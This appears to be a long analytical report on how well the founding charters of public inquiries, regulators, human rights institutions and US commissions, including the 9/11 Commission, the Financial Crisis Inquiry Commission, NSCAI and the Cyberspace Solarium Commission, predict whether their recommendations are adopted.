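The clearest change is that the government now publishes its progress on inquiry recommendations. The Grenfell inquiry had recommended a public record of inquiry recommendations and what became of them. The Cabinet Office launched the first in a series of online dashboards, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), in July 2025 and added *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) that November. *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) and *Fuller Inquiry* (2026), which concerned the abuse of bodies in hospital mortuaries, followed in March 2026. *Angiolini Inquiry recommendations* (2026) and *Cranston Inquiry recommendations* (2026) were added on 13 October 2026.

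These dashboards are an improvement for forecasters because they provide a dated public record for checking predictions about numbered recommendations. But the officials who maintain them work for the government whose progress they record, so a careful resolution criterion should name the law, budget or guidance that must exist rather than rely only on a status of "complete". The dashboards also cover only a few recent inquiries. It will take some years to learn whether publishing progress speeds up implementation.

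The other change, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, had not passed Parliament by September 2026. Known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster, it would require public bodies and officials to assist inquiries, with possible criminal penalties if they don't. It would cover non-statutory inquiries that ministers establish, which would narrow the gap between these and statutory inquiries. The bill's duty of candour should help inquiries find out what happened, but it doesn't address how the government responds to their findings.

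The terms of reference for Brian Langstaff's inquiry into the infection of NHS patients through contaminated blood asked him to consider the "nature, adequacy and timeliness" of the government's response. Langstaff interpreted this as permission to keep the inquiry open after its final report and monitor what the government did next. Ministers probably had the response to the original scandal in mind when they wrote the phrase, so it is doubtful evidence that they intended to allow this. Most other chairs can't do the same, because their terms contain no such phrase.

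### Coroners and the 56-day reply

In England and Wales, people and organisations that receive certain reports from coroners have a duty to reply. A coroner investigates violent or unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a report to whoever could reduce that risk. The recipient must reply within 56 days, although there is no penalty for failing to do so. The reply must either describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes no action.

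The best-known warning of this kind followed a 2009 fire that killed six people at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London. In March 2013 the coroner wrote to the communities secretary, Eric Pickles, under an earlier version of the same rules, and called for clearer official guidance on fire safety in buildings, among other things. Pickles replied in May and promised a new edition in 2016–17, but it had not appeared when Grenfell Tower burned in June 2017.

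The Lords committee believed that the Grenfell fire might have been prevented if the government had addressed the Lakanal House findings, though this is a judgement made in hindsight and Grenfell had many causes. The duty to reply got the coroner an answer within about eight weeks, including a date for the guidance, but nobody then had the job of checking whether the guidance had come out.

A response rate would be a misleading measure of success, because Lakanal House would count as a success. That one case can't show how often replies lead to no action. A useful study would have to follow each reply for several years and compare the promised action with what the recipient did. For a charter with a reply clause, this suggests checking whether the clause also requires a later progress report and names someone to receive it.

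### Human rights institutions and firm wording

British inquiries can't show what difference a charter's wording makes, because so many of them operate under the same Act. The charters of permanent bodies vary more. Almost 120 countries have a national human rights institution, an official body that promotes human rights and, in many countries, handles complaints from the public. The United Nations has encouraged governments to create them since the early 1990s, using a set of standards called the Paris Principles.

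In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram examined how closely governments followed the Paris Principles when designing their own institutions. They recorded 22 design safeguards in 107 countries. Some of the principles use firm language, while others are vague or optional. Comparing how closely governments followed each kind would normally be misleading, because negotiators save vague language for the subjects they disagree about, which are also the ones governments are least willing to act on. Linos and Pegram chose the Paris Principles because states had had almost no chance to weaken the controversial parts.

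Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, even though the principles aren't binding. Authoritarian states ignored the flexible terms or put less effort into them. So the choice between "shall" and "may" can matter even without a court to enforce it. However, this study examined what governments wrote into the founding laws of their institutions, not what the institutions went on to do.

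Their later article, *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), addresses that question with statistics and case studies. Linos and Pegram conclude that formal safeguards contribute "greatly" to the effectiveness of these institutions, even in authoritarian and transitional regimes. The result held when they moved the dividing line between democracies and autocracies. They found the power to handle complaints particularly useful because it helps an institution build broad support. People whose complaints it has resolved have a reason to defend it when a government wants to weaken it.

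This is the most encouraging evidence for predicting behaviour from a founding document, but "greatly" can't be converted into a change in probability. Another problem is that outside pressure could improve both the charter and the way a government treats the institution afterwards. *The design of national human rights institutions* found stronger institutions in countries that receive more American aid and in those subject to conditions for joining the European Union.

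Outside pressure also continues after the founding. Human rights institutions review one another, and those with the top "A" grade can speak in the UN Human Rights Council. Reviewers have downgraded institutions in Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela. A government that ignores its own statute therefore risks embarrassment abroad, which may partly explain why the statute has an effect in countries with weak courts.

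Even in an established democracy, a founding law may not protect a body's resources. Linos and Pegram cite a 2012 Guardian report that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission was losing half its workforce. The commission kept its legal status throughout.

### Regulators and their political independence

Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, measured how strongly regulators' legal independence was linked to their independence from politicians in practice. The sample was 87 agencies in 17 West European countries, covering seven sectors, including energy, telecoms and food safety.

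Hanretty and Koop measured formal independence by scoring provisions in the agencies' statutes, such as how long the head serves, whether the government can dismiss the head, and who controls the budget. They weighted each provision by how well it distinguished agencies with high formal independence from those with low. Whether the head may hold another government post was among the most informative provisions, while who controls the budget or the hiring of staff was among the least. These weights reflect how provisions occur together in statutes, so they don't mean that money and staff are unimportant in practice.

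Actual independence is harder to observe, so Hanretty and Koop used the careers of 321 chief executives as a stand-in. They measured the overall rate of turnover and how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government. For example, after Greece's election in March 2004, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator.

The combined measure is reasonable but imperfect. A chief executive might keep the job for years by doing whatever ministers want, though Hanretty and Koop checked the longest-serving chief executives and found little sign of this. Cause and effect also overlap somewhat, since a statute that gives the head a long fixed term will tend to reduce turnover directly.

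They then estimated the effect of the statute while holding other conditions constant, including the rule of law and the number of political actors whose consent a government needs. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence, a typical difference between two agencies, went with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, or about a quarter of its standard deviation of 0.82. A difference in the rule of law about as large as that between Spain and the United Kingdom went with an increase of roughly 0.5 in actual independence.

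Hanretty and Koop call the statute's effect modest, and it may be less certain than their main results suggest. The effect was no longer statistically significant at the 10 per cent level when they counted new chief executives over the nine or twelve months after a change of government.

More important for forecasting, their notes give a correlation of just 0.03 between formal and actual independence before any adjustment for other conditions. That accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation between agencies. Someone who read all 87 statutes without knowing which countries they came from would have learned almost nothing about which regulators were independent in practice.

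The likely explanation is that strong statutes were more common where other conditions were worse, because legislators who distrust their politicians have more reason to write protections into the law. If so, the protections help, but they only make up for a disadvantage. A forecaster should therefore learn more from comparing two regulators in the same country, or in countries with similar traditions, than from comparing Greece with Germany.

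The study also helps explain why the power to end British inquiries has gone unused. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad powers that nobody intends them to use regularly. In other countries, politicians are more used to ignoring a law that restrains them. The same clause can therefore mean different things in different countries. *The independence of regulatory authorities* argues more generally that statutes shape a regulator's autonomy without fully determining it.

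Some of the most effective political pressure is legal. In Portugal, the government declined to reappoint the head of the competition authority after disputes over his aggressive action against former state-owned companies. The government did not have to break the law, because his statutory protection lasted only until the end of his term.

### What applies to a temporary commission

Reappointment matters much less for a commission that will dissolve after its report. Its members usually have no second term to seek, so they may be freer than regulators to criticise the government. The founder influences the commission mainly by choosing its first members and setting its terms of reference. Both are public at the start, so a temporary commission's independence is somewhat easier to judge in advance than a regulator's.

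A commission can't build support by handling complaints as easily as a human rights institution, which can do so over many years and thousands of cases. It has to rely on supporters who already exist. British inquiries often have them in the victims' groups that campaigned for an inquiry. An agenda commission on a technical subject may have no comparable group, and its charter can't create one.

In other commissions too, the power to compel evidence mainly helps predict what a report will contain. This is probably also true of subpoena power in US commissions, such as those on the 9/11 attacks and the financial crisis. A body that relies on voluntary cooperation, as the UK AI Security Institute does for access to AI models, cannot compel a company that refuses. None of the British evidence suggests that compulsory powers make a government more likely to adopt the resulting recommendations,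 so they justify little increase in a forecast of adoption.

Firm wording should help here too, though Linos and Pegram studied how governments design institutions, not how they answer reports. A clause that says who must reply, by when and with what content is more useful than an invitation to consider the findings. A permanent regulator can ask again next year, but a temporary commission has usually closed by the time the promised action is due. Its charter therefore needs to give the follow-up to someone else, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee, or let the commission stay open long enough to do it, as Langstaff's did.

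## The 9/11 Commission and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission

When Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009, it copied much of the charter it had written for the 9/11 Commission in 2002. Congress created both by statute and gave each ten members, subpoena power and about a year and a half to report. The 9/11 Commission published a unanimous report in July 2004, and by December Congress had reorganised the intelligence agencies in response. The financial crisis commission published a majority report and two dissents in January 2011, six months after President Obama signed the main reform of financial regulation. Two cases on such different subjects can't prove which difference was decisive, but they show that the features the charters shared didn't distinguish the successful commission from the disappointing one.

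### The two charters side by side

The terms in the table come from the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* and from the fraud law that created the later commission. The budget figures come from two law review articles, Perino's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the Politics of Governmental Investigations* (2012) and Ross, Prober and Gillett's *The Rise and Permanence of Quasi-Legislative Independent Commissions*.

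| | 9/11 Commission | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the law | 27 November 2002 | 20 May 2009 |
| Who appoints | President 1, Republican leaders 4, Democratic leaders 5 | Majority (Democratic) leaders 6, minority (Republican) leaders 4 |
| Party limit | At most five members from one party | Chair and vice-chair from different parties |
| Subpoena | Chair and vice-chair together, or six votes | Chair and vice-chair together, or a majority including one minority appointee |
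| First budget | $3 million | No sum in the law; Congress first provided $8 million |
| Final budget | $15 million | $9.8 million |
| Who hires staff | Chair, after consulting the vice-chair | Chair and vice-chair jointly |
| Scope | The attacks, with eight suggested areas | The crisis, with 22 required topics, plus the collapse of each major institution |
| Deadline | 18 months (27 May 2004) | 15 December 2010 |
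| Report | July 2004, after an extension | 27 January 2011, six weeks late |
| Required content | Findings, conclusions and recommendations | Findings and conclusions |

The two commissions had different subpoena rules, but both kept one party from issuing subpoenas alone. The 9/11 Commission had five members from each party, so a six-vote majority had to include at least one member from each. The financial crisis commission had six Democratic appointees, who could have outvoted the Republicans if the rules hadn't also required the vote of at least one Republican appointee. Congress added that requirement late. *The New "Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission"* (2009), by the law firm Davis Polk, notes that earlier versions of the bill required only a simple majority.

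The minority on the financial crisis commission had no such protection when the commission voted on its report. Six votes were enough to send the report, and the Democratic appointees had six, so they could proceed without compromising. The 9/11 statute called for findings and recommendations that a majority of members had agreed on, which on an evenly split commission again meant winning over someone from the other party. Of the differences between the two texts, this one fits the results best.

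Few experts would have read it that way at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for a Congressional Commission on the Financial Crisis* (2009) compared six rival bills three weeks before the law passed. It noted that most congressional commissions were evenly split or had a majority of one, which made a majority of two unusual, but it warned that equal numbers might promote partisanship on an inherently partisan subject. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, had a similar complaint about his own charter. Perino quotes his recipe for failure, which was to take a controversial topic, have the most partisan people in each party appoint five members each, and make the report due in a presidential election season.

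### How the 9/11 Commission got its law

President Bush had not wanted the 9/11 Commission. He preferred to leave the investigation to the congressional intelligence committees, which were already holding a joint inquiry. Families of the victims campaigned publicly for an independent body, and the White House dropped its opposition in September 2002.

The 9/11 Commission started badly. Bush chose Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as chair, and the Democrats chose George Mitchell, a former Senate majority leader, as vice-chair. Both resigned within a month over conflicts of interest, as *Birth of the 9/11 Commission* recounts. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, replaced them. The commission started with $3 million, while the government was providing about $50 million to investigate the loss of the space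 shuttle Columbia. Congress later gave the commission another $12 million.

The most serious dispute over access concerned the daily intelligence briefings that Presidents Clinton and Bush had received. Subpoena power was of little use because the White House could claim executive privilege, the president's right to withhold certain internal documents, and the court case might have outlasted the commission. Kean and Hamilton instead used press conferences and interim reports to publicize agencies' delays and refusals to hand over documents.

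In early 2004 the White House accepted a compromise that let a team of four read every briefing item the commission had asked for. The team wrote a 7,000-word report and briefed the other members on it. All ten members also received the full text of an item on al-Qaeda from 6 August 2001. The commission issued only three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City, according to a survey of six commissions that Andy Wright introduced for the website Just Security. None led to litigation.

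Publicity worked because it was politically dangerous to obstruct an inquiry that bereaved families had demanded. For the same reason, members of both parties had a lot to lose by making it partisan, though some tried anyway. Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly blamed commissioner Jamie Gorelick for failings before the attacks, and White House staff helped Republican members prepare questions to discredit a hostile witness.

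Kean and Hamilton got their unanimous report partly by telling the staff to describe events and leave out judgements. Perino thinks this had a drawback, since the report avoided blaming individuals, including both presidents. The members could agree on the facts and the reforms because they gave up on agreeing about who was at fault.

Congress extended the deadline through a second law, which the 9/11 Commission's *About the Commission* lists among the commission's founding documents. The law moved the report from late May to July 2004, further into the campaign season that Kean had worried about. The timing turned out to help, as Congress cut short its August recess to hold hearings and candidates across the country took up the recommendations. In December, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence to oversee the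 separate agencies.

By then the commission no longer existed. Its original statute gave it up to 60 days after the report to testify and distribute copies, but it closed after 30, on 21 August 2004. Ross and colleagues credit some members with continuing to press successfully for reform after that. Congress passed another law based on the recommendations in 2007, and Kean and Hamilton were still publishing assessments of progress in 2011. A reader of the charter could have predicted that the commission would close soon after reporting, but not that members would keep campaigning for years.

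The attacks alone don't explain the December law. The report appeared almost three years after them, and before 2001 most of the panels in Zegart's review had proposed much the same reorganisation without success. The commission's influence is harder to separate from the election's, because the report gave candidates something specific to support just when they needed it.

### Counting the recommendations

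Ross and colleagues report that the government had enacted more than 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations by 2007. Sources disagree about how many there were. Straus gave the number as 48 in 2018 but wrote "numerous" in 2022. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tenth Anniversary Report Card*, from a group that Kean and Hamilton led, lists 41, nine of them unfinished in 2011. That means 32 of 41, or 78 per cent, were finished, slightly below the 2007 figure. If there were 48 and the report card left out seven, the rate could be between 67 and 81 per cent.

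The counts probably differ because some of the report's recommendations contain smaller ones. GAO's *Summary of Recommendations* (2004), a list by Congress's audit office, separates formal recommendations from sub-recommendations and includes only some of the sub-recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* reviews progress by theme, which avoids the problem. Forty-one is the best number to use because it comes from the commission's former leaders.

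Many of the recommendations would be hard to score however they were counted. One is that the government should define its message and what it stands for. Another is that the United States must openly confront the problems in its relationship with Saudi Arabia. GAO noted that the president already had the authority to act on both, so new legislation wouldn't show whether the government had adopted them. The proposal for a national intelligence director makes a much better forecasting question, because it is easy to check whether Congress has created the post by a given date. The 80 per cent figure also covers about three years, so it isn't comparable with Tama's adoption rates for crisis commissions, which cover only two years.

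### Three accounts of the financial crisis

Supporters of the financial crisis commission wanted different things from it. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called for a new "Pecora Commission". Ferdinand Pecora, a lawyer, ran a Senate investigation of Wall Street in the 1930s, and his hearings built public support for the banking and securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The statute instead required the commission to explain what had caused the crisis. Perino thinks this confusion about the commission's purpose was one of the main reasons it failed.

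The members also disagreed about whether Congress should wait for them. At their first public meeting, in September 2009, Brooksley Born urged Congress to pass reforms quickly, before an economic recovery made them seem less urgent. Peter Wallison said Congress should find out what caused the crisis before it legislated.

Congress passed financial reform without waiting for the commission's report, and the commission was slow to start. Congressional leaders named its members on 15 July 2009, eight weeks after the law that created it (Gibson Dunn, *Congress Appoints Commissioners to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, 2009). The commission named 14 senior staff in December 2009, the month the House passed its version of the reform, and held its first public hearing in January 2010. The Senate passed its version in May, and Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July. Even a report delivered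 on the statutory date in December 2010 would have come about five months too late to shape the act.

Perino defends Congress's decision not to wait for the commission's findings. Republicans won the House in November 2010 and immediately tried to repeal Dodd-Frank, so a delayed bill would probably never have passed. Congress may therefore have been right to act early, but the findings then came too late for the decision they were best placed to inform.

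Accounts differ on how readily the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission should have used subpoenas. It issued its first in April 2010, 11 months after its creation, to the credit rating agency Moody's. In June it subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, which had delayed for months and then delivered five terabytes of unindexed material. Perino argues that the chair, Phil Angelides, should have subpoenaed companies routinely from the start, because banks are used to subpoenas and can't claim executive privilege. Ross and colleagues, whose law firm had clients before the commission, say it used subpoenas frequently, and they prefer the 9/11 Commission's restraint. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses, so a lack of evidence was probably not its main problem.

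The members disagreed about what the evidence meant. The six Democratic appointees supported the main report. Three of the Republican appointees dissented together, and Wallison wrote a separate dissent that blamed federal housing policy alone. He had been making that argument in print since September 2008, so in July 2009 a well-informed reader of the membership list could have predicted at least one dissent.

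Bill Thomas, the vice-chair, blamed the charter because it let any six members send the report. He said the majority therefore had no need to seek consensus, and it showed the minority its final findings only four days before the vote. Perino agrees only in part, because the majority still needed Republican support for people to take the report seriously. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, another Republican appointee, remembered members working through their differences for most of the investigation and thought partisanship took over only near the end.

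The report came out after Dodd-Frank had become law, and that timing probably deepened the split. Wallison wrote to the other Republican members that their statements should not undermine efforts by the new House majority to change or repeal the act. House Democrats published the message in 2011 to defend the commission against a Republican investigation, so they had reason to select damaging material. Even so, the message suggests that some members were by then writing for or against an existing law as well as explaining the crisis.

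The vote to miss the December deadline also divided the commission by party. Charles Blahous, who had directed a presidential commission, wrote that month that this one was "essentially disintegrating".

### Whether it should have proposed reforms

The financial crisis commission had an answer to the charge that it changed nothing, because it had pointed out in its report that Congress asked what caused the crisis and did not ask for policy recommendations. It compared its role to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents so that others can prevent the next one.

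The statute supports this defence. The 9/11 law called for "recommendations for corrective measures", and the 2009 law left those words out. Congress had an alternative in a rival bill, introduced by the Republican Darrell Issa, that would have called for measures to prevent "further economic breakdown". Because Congress did not ask the financial crisis commission for recommendations and it made none, it should be left out of the average adoption rate rather than counted as zero. Unlike the 9/11 Commission, it also had a duty to refer anyone who might have broken the law to the US attorney general or a state attorney general.

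The commission's explanation of the crisis was still only moderately successful. A financial crisis is usually harder to explain than a plane crash. Economists still debate the causes of the Great Depression, and in 2010 each party wanted the other to take the blame for the latest crisis. The ten commissioners produced three conflicting accounts, which gave Congress no shared starting point. But a reader may learn more from a frank majority report and its dissents than from a unanimous report that avoided the question of blame. The commission may therefore have contributed to public understanding, even though it had little visible effect on legislation.

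### What a reader could have known on the founding day

The statute that created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission on 20 May 2009 allowed six members to send the report and did not ask for recommendations. On that basis alone, a forecaster could have put the chance that Congress would enact one of the commission's recommendations within two years close to zero. The statute also set the report date six weeks after the mid-term elections, but a reader needed the record of the Senate debate in April to see that this would probably be too late. In that debate, Senator Christopher Dodd argued for an outside commission partly because senators were already busy drafting financial reform.

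The families' campaign was equally visible in 2002, though the charter doesn't mention it. The financial crisis harmed far more people, but they don't seem to have had an organisation with similar influence over the commission that investigated it.

Other features would have misled a forecaster. The financial crisis commission's first budget was more than twice the 9/11 Commission's, and its deadline allowed slightly more time. Its vice-chair had an equal say in hiring staff, which should have reassured the minority. A forecaster in 2002 who knew about the president's opposition, the $3 million initial budget and the election-year deadline could reasonably have rated the 9/11 Commission below average for a crisis commission.

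Ross and colleagues add a third case, the Commission on Wartime Contracting, and conclude that success depends on a flexible scope, members who seem independent of politics, careful use of powers and a link to wider reform. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors. But the contracting commission had an even party split and no subpoena power, and it reached unanimous conclusions. This slightly strengthens the case for paying attention to party balance and slightly weakens the case for treating subpoena power as a sign of success.

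Much of what saved the 9/11 Commission came after its founding, including the extra money and time, the compromise over the briefings and the change of chair. *Fixing the national security state*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis that mainly studied the Columbia accident board and the Iraq Study Group, argues that commissions earn credibility while they investigate and don't simply inherit it from eminent members. It attributes much of that credibility to aggressive professional staff. If that is right, a forecaster would still have a lot to learn after seeing the full list of members. Kean's independence was hard to foresee. According to Perino, the White House chose him because it thought he was unlikely to embarrass the president.

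## Two US technology commissions: the National Security Commission on AI and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The annual defence act that Congress passed in 2018 created both commissions. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) had to advise on artificial intelligence in defence and intelligence, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had to find a strategy for protecting the country from cyberattacks. Both were agenda commissions that could only advise. They worked at about the same time and sent many of their proposals to the same congressional committees, but only the Solarium commission had sitting members of Congress. Two commissions are rarely this easy to compare. There is also a forecast of the AI commission's success, made before it had recommended anything.

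### The forecast of January 2019

Tama and Kirchhoff wrote their memo to the AI commission on 11 January 2019 and briefed it in March. They told the members that "a betting political scientist" would guess that about half of the commission's recommendations would lead to some government action. That estimate was Tama's adoption rate for agenda commissions, which is 48 per cent when partial adoption is included.

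They did not adjust for the commission's charter, although Tama's own results suggested a lower number for a commission that Congress created with a broad mandate. The 48 per cent average includes panels that presidents appointed for narrower tasks.

The forecast also had no date and no rule for deciding what counted as "some government action". By the rules of Tama's study, it meant that the government would at least partly adopt about half of the final report's main proposals within two years. Because 48 per cent is close to even odds for any one proposal, the forecast was useful only as an estimate of the total number adopted.

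The memo advised the commission to frame its subject widely from the start, because Congress had asked about keeping a national lead in technology as well as about the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It argued that a national strategy on AI would give the specific recommendations more power. This advice is awkward coming from a co-author whose study had found that narrow mandates do better. The two positions can be reconciled, because Congress had already written the wide mandate and might have been disappointed by a commission that ignored half of it. Another concern in the memo was how people would understand AI, which an adoption rate doesn't measure. But judging by the statistics, a wide framing would probably lead to fewer adoptions, and the released text doesn't mention this.

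The government blacked out most of the practical advice, on staffing, building coalitions and timing reports, before giving the memo to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had sued the commission for its records. The forecasters also had some ties to the commission. Kirchhoff was then leading a project at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission. The staff list in NSCAI's *Final Report* later named Kirchhoff among the outside contributors, along with Amy Zegart, who had found that earlier intelligence panels achieved little.

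### The AI commission's charter and reports

The AI commission's charter gave it an estimated $5 million a year and a staff of 26, according to the WIRED article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Over three years that comes to about $15 million, the amount the 9/11 Commission eventually received. Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Department of Commerce one. The commissioners, none of whom was a sitting legislator, included Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; senior people from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google's cloud business; and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence.

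NSCAI still had good links with government. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, wrote in his *Letter from the Executive Director* that many agencies had lent it civilian and military staff and members of Congress and their aides had worked closely with it. Two of the commission's own staff handled relations with Congress.

Congress required interim reports from the NSCAI, but the commission published more often than it had to. It issued an initial report in July 2019, interim reports that November and in October 2020, two quarterly memos and a series of papers on the pandemic. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* explains that the commission wanted proposals to be ready when Congress wrote its defence and budget bills. It therefore ran less risk of reporting too late than the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission did.

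The AI commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021 with the support of all its members. The report contained more than 60 recommendations, some extending to 2032, according to GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*. It also included draft laws and executive orders. The commission stayed open until 1 October and planned to use the time to get specific proposals into the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. It had about three times as long for this work as the 9/11 Commission's statute had allowed.

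### What became of the AI commission's recommendations

The best count comes from the National Security Commission on AI itself. It said that 19 of its recommendations were in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which Congress approved in December 2020. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* reports that the commission put the number at "over 19" when it announced that it was closing. The commission counted a recommendation if the act contained it.

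This count can't be turned into an adoption rate, because it isn't clear how many recommendations to divide by. Dividing by the 66 in the October 2020 interim report would give 29 per cent. But both chambers had already passed their versions of the bill in July, so many of the 19 probably came from earlier memos. The 60-odd recommendations in the final report came after the act passed.

The next defence act took up more of the AI commission's recommendations. Two members of the House Armed Services Committee, Democrat Jim Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik, got nearly a dozen into the committee's version of the bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. The Senate committee's *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary* says only that the bill implements "a number of" them. If all the House amendments survived and none repeated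 earlier provisions, the two acts contained about 30 recommendations, roughly half the number in the final report. Action by the president or the Pentagon would add to that total. Tama and Kirchhoff's forecast therefore looks about right or somewhat low, but these figures aren't enough to score it properly.

WIRED reported that one act included 19 of the commission's recommendations. The newsletter article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) cites WIRED but claims that over 190 laws in 2021 contained the commission's recommendations, so a reader who didn't check the source could greatly overestimate the commission's effect on legislation.

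Congress also required the Pentagon to reply to the commission's recommendations, a requirement the British inquiries lacked. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* describes section 247 of the act, which required the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees whether the department intended to carry out each recommendation addressed to it. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the reports were to be annual and had to include timelines, resources and reasons for any refusal. This is close to the ideal clause for a forecaster, but it wasn't in the charter, because Congress added it after the commission's final report. It was also a sign that the committees already took the commission seriously.

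The adopted recommendations that WIRED described were fairly easy for the Pentagon to accept. One made the director of the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary of defence. Another used an existing exchange programme to bring in specialists from technology companies. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the commission mostly favoured deploying AI over constraining it and had failed to recommend a comprehensive privacy law. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted" because several members' companies were competing for Pentagon contracts. Bajraktari replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that legislators and agencies had chosen them.

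Whoever is right about the conflicts of interest, the criticism affects how much the count shows about the commission's influence, because a commission will tend to have a high adoption rate if it asks a department to do more of what the department and its suppliers already want. Late in 2021 Congress was still considering two proposals that would have been better tests of that influence. One would have given each military service and national security agency a senior leader working full-time on responsible AI, and the other would have required privacy and civil liberties assessments for AI systems that involve people in the United States.

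### How the Solarium commission worked

The Solarium commission took its name from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union. Four of its 14 members sat in Congress, four came from the executive branch and six came from outside government. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, co-chaired it. The other two legislators were Langevin, who later sponsored the AI commission's amendments, and the Republican senator Ben Sasse.

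The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had poor prospects by Tama's measures because Congress had created it, no particular crisis had prompted it, and its mandate was wide. *Recipe for Success* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), acknowledges all this and attributes the commission's good results mainly to how it worked, drawing on interviews with its members and staff. FDD houses the commission's successor organisation, so the account comes from people with reason to be proud of the commission.

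The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020 and turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft laws. Nine months later, the defence act for 2021 included 22 of the Solarium commission's provisions and 19 of the AI commission's recommendations.

The statute's requirement that federal agencies send representatives, which FDD calls unique, may have mattered as much as the legislators did. Commissioner Suzanne Spaulding explained that officials usually see a commission's report only when it is finished and then take months to review it, by which time the administration is often nearly over. Officials who helped write the Solarium report already knew what was in it. One adviser suggested that they cooperated because Congress might otherwise have passed laws they didn't like.

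### Five years of progress counts

In the defence act for 2021 Congress also told the Solarium commission to review how the government was carrying out its recommendations and to report every year. A successor organisation, CSC 2.0, has continued the reviews. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gives the results for the original 82 recommendations, including the latest count, from October 2025:

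| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implemented | 22.0% | 30.5% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| Nearing implementation | 13.4% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.7% | 34.1% |
| On track | 43.9% | 26.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Limited progress | 15.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Significant barriers | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

A recommendation is "implemented" if it is in a law or executive order, or if the government has taken some other definitive action on it. "Nearing implementation" covers recommendations that the government has partly carried out and those in a bill or order with a clear path to approval. A recommendation can be "on track" even if a bill is only under consideration.

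FDD treats the 2022 figures as the result after two years and says the government had by then fully or partly implemented 58 per cent of the recommendations, ten points above Tama's 48 per cent for agenda commissions. The whole lead comes from partly implemented recommendations, because the share fully implemented was 30.5 per cent, almost the same as Tama's 31 per cent. Some of the recommendations "nearing implementation" were in bills that hadn't passed, which Tama's method would presumably count as not adopted. Even the figures for full adoption aren't exactly comparable, because CSC 2.0 counts every recommendation, not just the main ones. The commission probably did better than its unpromising charter suggested, but on this evidence it was close to an average agenda commission after two years.

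The number of its recommendations that had been implemented kept rising, from 25 in 2022 to 39 in 2024, so a two-year limit would have missed at least 14 of them. In 2025 the number fell to 29, the first decline in the series.

Some of the setbacks were reversals. In June 2025 President Trump removed rules requiring federal contractors to submit proof that their software was secure. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of a centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats, which the Biden administration had re-established, as the commission had recommended.

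Congress had written the State Department's cyber bureau into law, and the law remained in force. But the ambassador's post had been vacant since January 2025 and the department had cut funding and staff, so Ma downgraded the recommendation from full to partial implementation. The office of the national cyber director, which the commission also proposed, is established by statute too, and the Senate confirmed its third director in August 2025. The statutes kept both bodies in existence but couldn't force an administration to fill their posts or fund them adequately.

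### When the successor keeps the score

CSC 2.0 advocates for the recommendations it scores. Mark Montgomery, formerly the commission's executive director, wrote the 2024 assessment with Jiwon Ma. CPO Magazine reports that FDD provides most of CSC 2.0's funding. An enthusiastic scorer can raise the result without inventing anything, by choosing which categories to add together. The *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) puts progress on the original 82 recommendations at "about 80 percent" by adding the 48 per cent already implemented to the 32 per cent nearing implementation.

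The summaries can also overstate progress. Ma's 2025 report covers 116 recommendations, the original 82 and 34 from later papers. Ma writes that more than three-quarters were implemented or nearing implementation, but the report's chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, which is 68 per cent. In a memo the same month, FDD said that three-quarters "have been implemented". Only 35 per cent of the original 82 had been implemented, so a forecast settled using the memo would have been wrong by about 40 percentage points.

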